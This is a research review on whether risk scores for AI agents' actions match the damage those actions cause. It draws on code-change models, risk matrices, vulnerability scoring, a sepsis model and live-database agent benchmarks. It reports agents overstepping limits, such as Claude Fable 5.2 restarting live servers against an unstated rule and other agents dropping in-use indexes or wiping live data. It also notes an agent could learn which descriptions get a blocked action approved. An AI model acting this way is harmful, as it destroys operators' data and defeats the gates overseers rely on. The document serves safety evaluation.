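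Even 29% is much better than Meta's result, so the base rate explains only part of the gap. Kurup and colleagues' test method may explain some of the rest. They divided the data into ten parts without regard to date, then repeatedly trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. The model could therefore learn from changes made after the ones it was scoring, or from closely related changes. They describe testing with data split by date as future work.

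The choice of changes may also have improved the model's results. The risky changes came from the 40 software packages with the most links to incidents, but the paper doesn't say whether the harmless changes came from the same packages. If they didn't, the model could do well by recognizing the packages. Features describing the code gave an F1 of 0.81 on their own, while features describing the size of the change gave only 0.57. Kurup and colleagues conclude that complex code is a better sign of risk than a large change. They may be right, but a model that recognized packages would give a similar result.

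They also tested a setup closer to how agent products work, in which a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each change. The model was given the change, its description, the extracted features and some business context, along with three risky and three safe examples. It caught 77.9% of the risky changes with a precision of 15.7%, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of all changes and had a false-block rate of about 22%. At Meta's base rate, its precision would be about 0.6%.

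Sonnet's result is some of the most direct evidence that a prompted language model can predict real incidents, even if most of its warnings are false. Kurup and colleagues treat the result as poor, and it is poor compared with their trained model's. But Sonnet did not train on this dataset, so the lack of a split by date can't have inflated its result. Flagging a quarter of the changes at random would have caught only a quarter of the risky ones. Meta's own model caught 60.8% of incidents when it flagged 27.3% of changes, though on different data. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Sonnet 3.7, and newer models may do better still.

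Prime Video had not yet tried its model on live releases. Kurup and colleagues next plan to score changes during live events without acting on the scores. This would be a much stronger test.

### Scores for operational changes

Besides changing code, engineers replace certificates, install updates and alter network settings. These jobs resemble an agent's work on a live system more than a code change does. Many companies record each job in a *change ticket*. According to *FIXME*, a ticket includes the purpose of the change, the team, the affected components and a plan for undoing it.

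Many companies score tickets with a questionnaire that the person requesting the change fills in. *SENTRY* (2026) points out that this rewards people who know which answers produce a low score. It proposes a model that scores each change using 27 structured features and the outcomes of similar past changes, which it finds by search.

Software at ING uses rules to score a change's risk from 0 to 100, based on factors such as the number of affected services, the complexity of the work and past incidents. Kapel and colleagues tested the score on about 30,000 changes from the last two months of their data. Its AUROC was 0.55, and only 4% of the changes rated high-risk caused a serious incident, compared with 2.4% of all changes over the full year.

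They then trained three models on earlier tickets. The best at ranking changes, XGBoost, had an AUROC of 0.71, similar to the estimate for Meta's logistic regression, and a precision of 5%. Kapel and colleagues preferred another model, LightGBM, with an AUROC of 0.67, because it had a higher "weighted recall", 0.91 compared with 0.56 for the rules. They interpret this measure as the share of relevant cases found. As they define it, though, it averages the recall for harmful and harmless changes according to how many there are of each:

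(harmful ÷ all) × (harmful caught ÷ harmful) + (harmless ÷ all) × (harmless passed ÷ harmless) = (harmful caught + harmless passed) ÷ all

Accuracy is the share of all changes that a model classifies correctly. Since 2.4% of the changes were harmful, a model that labeled every change safe would score 0.976 without catching any harmful ones. Kapel and colleagues count each harmful change three or five times, depending on the severity of the incident, but labeling every change safe would still score between 0.89 and 0.93. LightGBM's 0.91 is within that range, so it doesn't show how many incidents the model would have caught. The AUROC is better evidence that the trained models improve on the rules.

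The written description of the change influenced LightGBM's scores most, followed by the name of the component and the team assigned to the work. Kapel and colleagues warn that a team may look risky because it takes on harder jobs or reports more of its faults.

Kapel and colleagues summarize two studies in which IBM researchers trained similar models on the company's change records. One study used several kinds of classifier to separate problematic changes from successful ones, and the other found that decision trees had the highest recall. Their summary gives no error rates to compare with ING's.

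### What carries over to agent actions

The studies at Meta and ING show that past incidents contain enough information to rank new changes by risk, at least moderately well. There is no obvious reason why agent actions should be different, if someone kept the records. But an agent's command differs from a code change in ways that affect both the prediction and the cost of getting it wrong:

| | Code change | Agent's command |
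|---|---|---|
| Author's history | The developer's past changes, often over years | Often one model acting for many users |
| Earlier checks | Human review and automated tests | Often none except the risk score |
| What the scorer can read | The altered lines and the code around them | Sometimes only a short command that depends on files or data elsewhere |
| When it takes effect | Often after a staged release | Often at once |
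| How to undo it | Usually by restoring the previous version | Depends on the action; a sent email cannot be unsent |
| Record of harm | Links between changes and incidents | Rarely any |

In both of the Meta models that Mockus and colleagues describe, the best predictor was whether an earlier change to the same file had caused a severe incident. Harm is often concentrated in a few places. In one study they cite, 1% of a project's files were involved in more than 60% of the defects that customers reported. Incident history may also be the easiest feature to transfer to agent scoring. A scorer could check whether a database, server or script has been involved in earlier incidents, and whether a critical service depends on it.

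An author's history is harder to replace. If the same model writes every command, knowing the author doesn't help separate risky commands from safe ones. RADAR instead keeps a record for each runbook. An agent's changes can go live automatically only if its runbook has had no incidents and few reversals in the past 60 days, and has produced enough changes to judge. This could work for an agent that renews certificates every week, but not for a request that nobody has made before.

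At Meta, people review a change and automated tests run on it before it reaches users, so the incidents in the data are the ones those checks failed to prevent. A model trained on them learns to spot subtle failures. Agents may also make crude mistakes that a test or a colleague would have caught, such as deleting the wrong folder. Those could be easier to predict, but Meta's figures can't show that, because few such mistakes would have reached users and appeared in its data.

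The difference in timing matters most for the choice of threshold. At Meta, a false alarm before a weekend may delay a change until Monday, and engineers can often reverse a harmful change that gets through, so it can be reasonable to flag 113 changes for each incident caught, as the fine-tuned model does at the 5% threshold. An agent's user would probably start approving such warnings out of habit, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts. But flagging fewer actions is also more dangerous when a command can destroy data immediately. Making more actions reversible would ease this problem, for example by moving files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. RADAR similarly waits before it lands an agent's change, so that a person can still reject it. Meta has also tried to improve human review, and *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek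 and colleagues, 2026) describes its live experiments on who should review the riskiest changes.

Finally, several of these models rely on text that the author of the change wrote. Meta's language model uses the title and test plan, and ING's model depends heavily on the ticket's description. This works as long as authors describe their changes honestly and without the score in mind. An agent that retries after being blocked could learn within a single session which descriptions get an action approved. A scorer for agents would do better to rely on facts that the agent can't rewrite, such as the target's contents and past incidents.

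## Whether risk ratings in management, security and medicine match outcomes

Meta and Prime Video trained their models on incident records. Most agent scorers lack such records, and their risk levels come from someone's judgment of how dangerous a kind of action is. Safety managers, security teams and hospitals have rated risks for much longer, using methods that range from pure judgment to models fitted to millions of observations.

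### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Someone picks the row and column that fit a hazard, and the cell gives its priority. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces the matrix from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard. It has five levels of likelihood, which rise from "improbable" through "remote", "occasional" and "probable" to "frequent". For each level of severity, the table below shows which likelihoods lead to which priority:

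| Severity | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Remote or more likely | Improbable | None |
| Critical | Occasional or more likely | Remote | Improbable |
| Marginal | Frequent | Probable or occasional | Remote or improbable |
| Negligible | None | Frequent | All others |

Some agent scores are also risk matrices, such as the rubric that gives a "likely mild" risk and a "possible severe" risk the same grade.

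In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. Cox's own argument is a mathematical one about how well a matrix can reproduce a ranking by expected loss.

Suppose a matrix divides probability into five bands of 20 percentage points and loss into five bands of 20 hours. The cell for a 40–60% chance of losing 40–60 hours covers expected losses from 16 to 36 hours, all of which get the same rating. The next cell up, for a 60–80% chance of the same loss, covers 24 to 48 hours, so the two ranges overlap. A 58% chance of losing 58 hours (34 hours expected) falls in the lower cell, while a 62% chance of losing 42 hours (26 hours expected) falls in the higher one.

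Redrawing the bands moves the overlap but can't remove it. Expected loss rises along the edge that two cells share, so a hazard just inside the lower-rated cell at the high-loss end of the edge is worse than one just inside the higher-rated cell at the low-loss end. Every "red" hazard can therefore be worse than every "green" one only if no red cell shares an edge with a green cell. The matrix needs yellow cells between them, and those overlap with their neighbors too. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

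The errors can be large. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which two fuel leaks go through the military matrix:

| Leak | Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Fuel lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ounce, five times an hour | Frequent | Negligible | Medium | 52.5 pounds |
| 10 pounds, once a week | Frequent | Marginal or critical | High | 10 pounds |

The small leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, yet it gets the lower rating. An analyst could avoid this mistake by treating the leak as a single hazard that loses 52.5 pounds a week. The rating depends on how the analyst divides the loss into events. A scorer that rates one tool call at a time always treats each call as a separate event, so an agent that deletes one customer record in each of 5,000 calls may get 5,000 low scores.

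A matrix can even do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Take a matrix with only two bands on each side, divided at 50% and 50 hours. It rates a hazard "low" if both values are below the line, "medium" if one is above it and "high" if both are. The hazards below are invented:

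| Probability | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 hours | Medium | 9 hours |
| 40% | 35 hours | Low | 14 hours |
| 35% | 40 hours | Low | 14 hours |
| 10% | 65 hours | Medium | 6.5 hours |

Both "low" hazards are worse than both "medium" ones, so a random ranking would be better. The same reversal occurs for any set of hazards whose percentage and hours add up to 75. Agent actions may well follow a similar pattern, with many small mistakes and a few disasters, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

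Multiplying the ranks instead of looking them up in a table doesn't help. Krisper points out that ranks only put things in order, so multiplying a 3 by a 2 gives a meaningless 6. Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale has the same problem, because irreversible harm to a whole company (a 10) is surely far more than 1.4 times as bad as deleting rows from a production database (a 7). Calculating expected harm requires severity in a unit such as hours or dollars.

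### Disagreement between raters, and the case for matrices

Two people can rate the same hazard differently. Krisper's example is ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, under which raters judge how often a dangerous driving situation arises. One level covers situations that occur a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. It isn't clear which level applies to a situation that arises six times a year. Raters may also count how long a situation lasts instead of how often it occurs, which can change the result. They have a reason to choose the interpretation that gives a lower rating, because moving a borderline part from the strictest safety class to the one below can halve the development work.

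Risk matrices in use also contain plain errors. According to JPT's *Risk management*, a review of petroleum engineering papers found that most assigned colors inconsistently and that some "red" cells were less risky than some "yellow" ones.

Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this criticism. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says matrices can produce misleading ratings when users are inexperienced or biased, but argues that they also keep a workshop on track and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot replies to Cox and other critics that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs is like establishing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first.

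These are reasonable defenses of a matrix that experts fill in together and can overrule. They don't show that the ratings match outcomes, and they apply poorly to an automatic gate. When a scorer blocks or allows a command in a few seconds, experts don't discuss the rating first, so it has to be right on its own. Wolters Kluwer would rather have safety teams map out possible accidents and check the controls that prevent them than debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. For an agent, those controls would include backups and limited access to live data.

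### How consistently people score software vulnerabilities

A software *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The usual severity rating is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A rater answers eight questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one component is

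score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A are weights for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four reflect how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. A flaw that is as bad as possible on all seven scores 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the rater decides that the attack needs a user's help, the score falls to 8.8, and the label changes from "critical" to "high".

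Raters often disagree on such questions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 196 CVSS users each rated four of eight flaws. For one common type, in which an attacker stores malicious code on a website, 58% said the attack needed a user's help and the rest said it didn't. Participants also split about 60 to 40, for all five flaws studied, on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Agreement on that question was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

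Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions that experts had called difficult, so CVSS answers are probably more consistent than this on average. However, when 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating from their first. If changing one of a person's four ratings was enough to count, and changes were independent, about a quarter of individual ratings changed.

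More experience didn't make the ratings more accurate. The best predictor of accuracy was whether participants could correctly answer questions about specific cases in the official documentation, which 30% of them had never read. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that reviewer models made far fewer errors once they were given the rule to apply. One participant chose a plainly false answer because it produced the low score that seemed right. A reviewer model that gives its verdict before its reasons could also fit the reasons to the verdict, so a detailed rationale doesn't prove that the model followed the instructions.

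### Severity and actual attacks

FIRST, the international security association that publishes CVSS, says that a CVSS score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. The score does not estimate whether anyone will attack. Yet 59% of the participants used it to decide which flaws to fix first.

FIRST also publishes the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, explain how they built version 3:

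1. Security companies' sensors around the world recorded attempted attacks each day. From July 2016 to December 2022, they recorded attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws (6.4%).
2. The researchers described each flaw with 1,477 features, including its age, the software's vendor, whether attack code was public, and the answers behind its CVSS score.
3. They trained a model made of many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, on data from November 2021 to October 2022.
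4. They scored every flaw as it stood on December 1, 2022, and counted the attacks over the next 30 days.

EPSS therefore includes the CVSS answers, but with weights learned from attacks. The weights in the CVSS formula were not derived this way, and Wunder and colleagues cite a critique that found no empirical or theoretical justification for them.

Jacobs and colleagues compared the two scores by flagging about 15% of all flaws with each. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that now maintains the model, made a similar comparison in 2025 by matching the share of attacked flaws that each score caught:

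| Rule | Flaws flagged | Attacked flaws caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more, 2022 | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, 2022 | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS of 7 or more, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, 2025 | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Severity partly predicts which flaws are attacked. Flagging half of all flaws at random would catch half of the attacked ones, while selecting by CVSS severity caught three-quarters. But a score fitted to attacks achieved the same result with about an eighth of the effort. In the 2022 test, the EPSS probabilities also closely matched the observed frequency of attacks.

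Version 5, the latest, came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks attacked flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025. The company had found that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years, so even a model fitted to a huge record of outcomes needs regular retraining. A scorer for agents would probably need retraining more often, because agents change every few months.

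EPSS predicts whether sensors will record attempts to exploit a flaw, not whether those attempts will cause damage. Jacobs and colleagues count every recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. The sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a detection rule, and they don't distinguish attacks by criminals from those by researchers. Similarly, a model trained on agents' recorded incidents would learn to predict the kinds of harm that people notice and write down.

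### Tests of EPSS by outsiders

Outside researchers have tested EPSS against a different record, the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up the monthly EPSS scores that all 1,226 flaws in the catalog had received before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score at all. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

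The missing scores are a weakness, but the low scores don't show that EPSS was wrong. If 1,000 flaws are each correctly scored at a 5% chance of attack, about 50 will be attacked despite their low scores. Judging the forecasts also requires data on the roughly 950 that weren't attacked, but the catalog contains only flaws that attackers exploited.

Koscinski and colleagues also compared CVSS, EPSS and two other systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Of the 13 flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, 12 had CVSS scores of at least 7, while nine had EPSS scores below 0.1. But a high CVSS score did little to single out the exploited flaws, because more than half of all 600 were in the three highest CVSS bands.

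After scores were sorted into equal bands, agreement between the systems was close to zero, partly because most EPSS scores are near the bottom of the scale and most CVSS scores are near the top. That difference would produce low agreement even if both systems ranked the flaws identically. But the rankings also differed, and only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists. Koscinski and colleagues attribute this to the systems measuring different things, such as how dangerous a flaw is or whether someone will exploit it soon. Agent scores could disagree for the same reason. If one product rates permission and another rates severity, their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

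In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a fairer test. They took each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication, flagged the top 5% under each scoring system, and counted how many of the flagged flaws CISA listed in the next 180 days. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | CVSS range, depending on ties |
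|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3–9 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |

Flagging 5% at random would have caught about 2 of the 40. In the 2025 group, EPSS caught 14 flaws that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught 3 that EPSS missed. If the systems were equally good and the flaws were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The 2026 group is too small to show which system is better. In each period, more than half of the listed flaws were caught by neither system.

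In the 2025 group, CISA later listed 16 of the 1,919 flaws that EPSS flagged, a precision of 0.8%. The company's own test of version 4 found a precision of 47%. The two tests cover different sets of flaws, but much of the gap comes from counting different outcomes, because the sensors record attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month and CISA lists far fewer. Anyone who reports the precision of an agent scorer should likewise say whether "harm" means any unwanted change or only a serious incident.

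The last column of the table reflects ties in CVSS scores. So many flaws scored 9.8 that the score alone could not determine the list, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places by publication date. CVSS has at most 101 possible values. Many agent scorers have only four or five levels, so ties will be far more common. If a scorer rates 300 actions "high" and a team has time to check 50, the score doesn't help the team choose which 50.

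Outsiders can't inspect the data or code behind EPSS. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, made this complaint about version 2. But FIRST archives every day's scores, so anyone can check old forecasts against later events. None of the companies that score agent actions publishes a comparable archive.

Defenders often use CVSS for severity alongside EPSS for likelihood, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). Because the two scores are separate, each can be tested on its own, as can Codex's separate ratings for risk and authorization.

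### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Outside tests of clinical prediction models were disappointing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models did worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests, and that results varied widely between studies.

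One likely reason is that the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's measured accuracy could include warnings that came too late to be useful. An agent scorer's accuracy could be inflated in the same way if its test set included actions that the user had just objected to.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, where 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. For each system, they found the score at which an alert would catch 60% of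 the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | False alarms among other visits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Epic's original model ran silently on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and precision between 7% and 14%. The new version did better at every site, which suggests that Epic learned from the outside tests. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original.

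The same score meant different things at different sites, even though each site had trained the model on its own patients. An alert threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Codex's first reviewer approved requests that scored below 80, but a score of 80 may not carry the same risk at a bank as at a game studio.

The results also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there instead of 60%. Agent scorers have a similar gap when some actions skip review, as file edits do in Claude Code.

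The alerts may also have affected which patients were labeled as having sepsis. Doctors saw the new model's alerts during the study, and the definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could help make a patient count as a case by prompting those orders, or prevent a case by leading to early treatment. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, so neither effect was likely to be large unless the two canceled out.

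Accuracy also depends on whether researchers count visits or individual scores. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a forecast for the next four hours, precision fell to 2–4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. An agent session can also contain dozens of actions, so a scorer that is good at identifying sessions that end badly may still be poor at identifying the harmful action, which is the one a gate has to stop.

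Companies that buy an agent product usually get a risk scorer that its developer tuned on other systems. They could start by recording its scores without acting on them, then compare those scores with the damage that followed to decide where to set the threshold for their own systems.

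## What happened when scored agent actions were run

Few published studies compare a judgment of risk made before an agent acts with the damage that follows. Most of them involve databases, which suit these tests because a program can fill a database with invented records, let an agent work on it, count exactly what is missing afterwards, and restore everything for the next run.

### PGAIBench

In November 2026, PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* reported a test of leading language models on live databases. The databases ran Postgres, a widely used database program, on pairs of servers. In each pair, the *primary* accepted changes, and the *standby* copied them and could answer read-only queries. While the models worked, other programs kept querying the databases as customers would.

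Acting alone, the models broke these live systems 13 times. In all five attempts at one task, Claude Fable 5.2 broke an unstated rule against restarting the server, even though it tied for the top score. Three of those attempts broke a live primary. The other two stopped during a rehearsal, and only because they crossed a limit the model itself had set.

PostgresAI then tried a design that divides the work among three parts:

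1. An "Analyst" model investigates the problem and drafts a change, but it cannot write to the live database.
2. An "Actor", which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, rehearses each step on a copy of both servers. It stops if queries fail, if the change blocks other work, or if the standby stops keeping up.
3. An "Auditor", an independent model, reads the proposed change and the measurements from the copy. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back.

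The Actor applies only approved steps to the live database. To test this, PostgresAI replayed changes that the models had already made, so it could compare each decision with what the change had done:

| Result on the live servers | Changes | Blocked | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Safe or unclassified | 378 | 1 | 377 |

The miss rate is 8% and the false-block rate is 0.3%. Both are measured against actual damage to a running system, whereas nearly all published error rates for agent scorers are measured against someone's opinion of the action.

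However, 13 harms is a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share blocked is 64% to 99.8%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 36%. This interval assumes that the 13 cases are independent. If they include Fable's three failures on one task, the effective sample is smaller.

PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning that it tested the design on failures it already had. Performance on new failures could be worse. A replay also can't show what happens after a rejection, when a live agent would try something else. Unclassified changes may also have done harm that nobody measured. If two of the 377 approved changes did, the system blocked 12 of 15 harmful changes, or 80%.

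PostgresAI also sells tools for monitoring and copying Postgres databases, so it benefits if customers decide to test changes on copies first. An outside replication would therefore be useful, though the failures are specific enough for any database engineer to check.

The results depended heavily on which model was the Auditor. For most models, evidence from the copy cleared up false alarms. But GLM-5.3 approved a change after seeing it run quickly on a small test table, although it would have locked other users out of the real table. Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted to noise in the measurements and blocked almost everything.

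### Why a command's text can hide its effect

Many of the failures that PostgresAI describes come from valid commands. Suppose an agent adds a rule to a table of orders, such as a ban on negative totals, while someone else is running a slow report on that table:

1. The command needs exclusive access to the table, so it waits for the report to finish.
2. Postgres makes every new query on the table wait behind the command.
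3. Customers' queries, which could have run alongside the report, now wait as well.

At 100 queries a second, 6,000 would be waiting after one minute. On a small table with no report running, the same command would finish almost at once. Part of the risk is visible in the command's text, because a careful engineer first sets a limit on how long the command may wait. The rest depends on what other people are doing when the command runs. A score for a database command may therefore be out of date within seconds, whereas a scorer that has read the Makefile can rely on it until someone edits the file.

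The harm from an action can also depend on facts on another server. A database *index* is a lookup structure that speeds up searches, and Postgres counts how often each server uses each index. In PostgresAI's test, Grok 4.7 dropped indexes because their counts on the primary were zero, but a standby was using them to answer queries, and its performance collapsed. A scorer that checked only the primary would have seen the same zero counts, which made the indexes look unused.

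The order in which an agent changes servers can also decide the result. Postgres has a setting for how many locks it makes room for. If an agent raises it on the primary before the standby, the standby stops applying new changes until someone raises the setting there too and restarts it. Making the same two edits in the opposite order avoids the problem.

Rehearsing an action on a copy of the system exposes many of these effects, but only if the copy resembles the live system. Dropping a table takes milliseconds on a test copy with 128 rows. In one of PostgresAI's scenarios, the table holds 5.1 terabytes, and dropping it can stall the standby server. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), the test system ran an older version than the live one, and *deadlocks*, in which transactions block each other, appeared only under the live system's load, so an agent could have rehearsed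 on the test system without seeing one.

### A list of forbidden commands, tested against real losses

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested a much simpler kind of scorer, a list of patterns that mark a command as dangerous. They scripted 22 typical mistakes, ran the scripts on four database programs and checked which records were permanently lost.

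On the three programs that have user accounts, 53 combinations of a mistake and a program caused permanent loss when nothing stood in the way. The stronger of two pattern lists prevented 38 of them:

| Mistake | Cases with permanent loss | Prevented by the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 6 |
| Overwriting many rows | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 6 |
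| Running a test-system cleanup on live data | 3 | 0 |
| Disguising a forbidden command | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 8 |

The overall 72% isn't an estimate for real mistakes, because Kaya and colleagues wrote the list and the mistakes together. The failures are more informative than that figure. A cleanup command aimed at the wrong environment is worded like any ordinary deletion, so no pattern in the wording marks it as dangerous.

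The wording of a command is not always enough to predict whether it will do harm. One scripted mistake opens a transaction (a group of commands that a user can cancel together), drops the orders table and then cancels the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restore the table, but MySQL and MariaDB make the drop permanent before the cancellation arrives. A rule that blocks every DROP would therefore prevent a real loss on MySQL and MariaDB but block a harmless action on PostgreSQL and SQLite.

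Kaya and colleagues also ran live agents, built on small open-weight models, on nine database programs. With default permissions, at least half of the trials contained a statement that matched a pattern for deleting or overwriting data, but only 392 of 3,887 (10%) ended in permanent loss of protected records. An alarm based on that pattern would therefore have been correct for at most about a fifth of the trials it flagged. In many of the other flagged trials, the agent did what the user asked. In a control task that requested one specific deletion, the pattern matched in 90% of trials.

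What happened after a destructive command depended heavily on the program. Each one below had 432 trials:

| Database program | Trials with loss at first | Trials with loss after recovery | What allowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | It saves a snapshot before emptying or dropping a table |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | It keeps a dropped table for eight minutes |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | Nothing in the tested setup |
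| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | Nothing in the tested setup |

One ClickHouse trial has no valid recovery result. A severity score that depends only on the command would rate dropping a table the same on Cassandra and MySQL. The recovery attempts came within seconds, so a ClickHouse user who noticed the drop after ten minutes would have a worse chance of recovery than these figures suggest. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results, but Cassandra's snapshot and ClickHouse's eight-minute delay are documented features.

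Backups mattered more than any rule. When Kaya and colleagues set up the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, all 68 scripted losses on the four programs became recoverable. They made each backup just before the mistake, with no real work in between, but a company that backs up nightly could lose up to a day's changes.

The live trials also measured damage separately from permission, which tests of authorization can't do. Of the 392 trials with permanent loss, 215 lost only a backup copy of the orders. In 154 of those, the user had told the agent to remove everything except five named tables, and the backup wasn't one of them. An authorization label based on the literal request would mark these deletions as permitted, but Kaya and colleagues count them as losses because an operator may depend on the backup.

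The researchers make a database tool. Their agents ran on models far weaker than those in commercial products. Frontier models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so the 10% loss rate doesn't apply to Claude Code or Codex. A database responds to a given command the same way whichever model wrote it, so the findings about database responses should hold for any agent.

### Benchmarks that measure damage without a prior score

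*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair 106 faults in running Postgres databases and checked whether each repair worked and stayed within safety limits. Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 32.7% of 848 automated runs and fixed it in 19.6%, but only 12.4% earned a "Safe Pass". The best automated system had a Safe Pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator.

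If a Safe Pass requires only a successful repair and no safety violation, more than a third of the successful repairs involved a safety violation (7.2 ÷ 19.6 = 37%). A reviewer who checked only whether the fault was fixed would have counted those repairs as good actions. The systems were built on models from before July 2026, and *DiagDBench* (2026) has since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on similar repairs.

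In DBA-Bench, Chen and colleagues measured how often agents work safely, but their headline results don't include a verdict on each action before it ran. PostgresAI added that verdict in PGAIBench, which makes it possible to calculate a miss rate.

Other benchmarks also run the actions. *SABER* (2026) judges coding agents partly by how they leave a project's files, and Kaya and colleagues report that every model it tested took harmful actions more than 54% of the time. Its sealed containers don't fully reproduce shared permissions or long-running services, so it may miss harm to other people's work. *SafeClawBench* (2026) records separately whether a model agrees to an attack and whether harm then occurs in the test system. Text-based labels don't separate the two. *SafeClawBench* warns against reading its figures as incident rates.

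A researcher could turn some of these benchmarks into tests of risk scores with little extra work. Kaya and colleagues have published the records of all 12,384 of their live trials, including a measure of what was destroyed in each. A reviewer model could score each recorded command without seeing what followed, and the researcher could compare the scores with the losses without running new database trials. The reviewer would need the same context it gets in a real product, and weak agents may make cruder mistakes than strong ones.

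### Harm that no single step contains

Valkey, one of the programs Kaya and colleagues tested, stores data in numbered databases. In their setup, live data was in database 0, where every connection starts, and test data was in database 1. To empty the test data, an agent had to send `SELECT 1` and then `FLUSHDB`, which empties the selected database. In 23 trials, an agent skipped the `SELECT` and wiped the live data.

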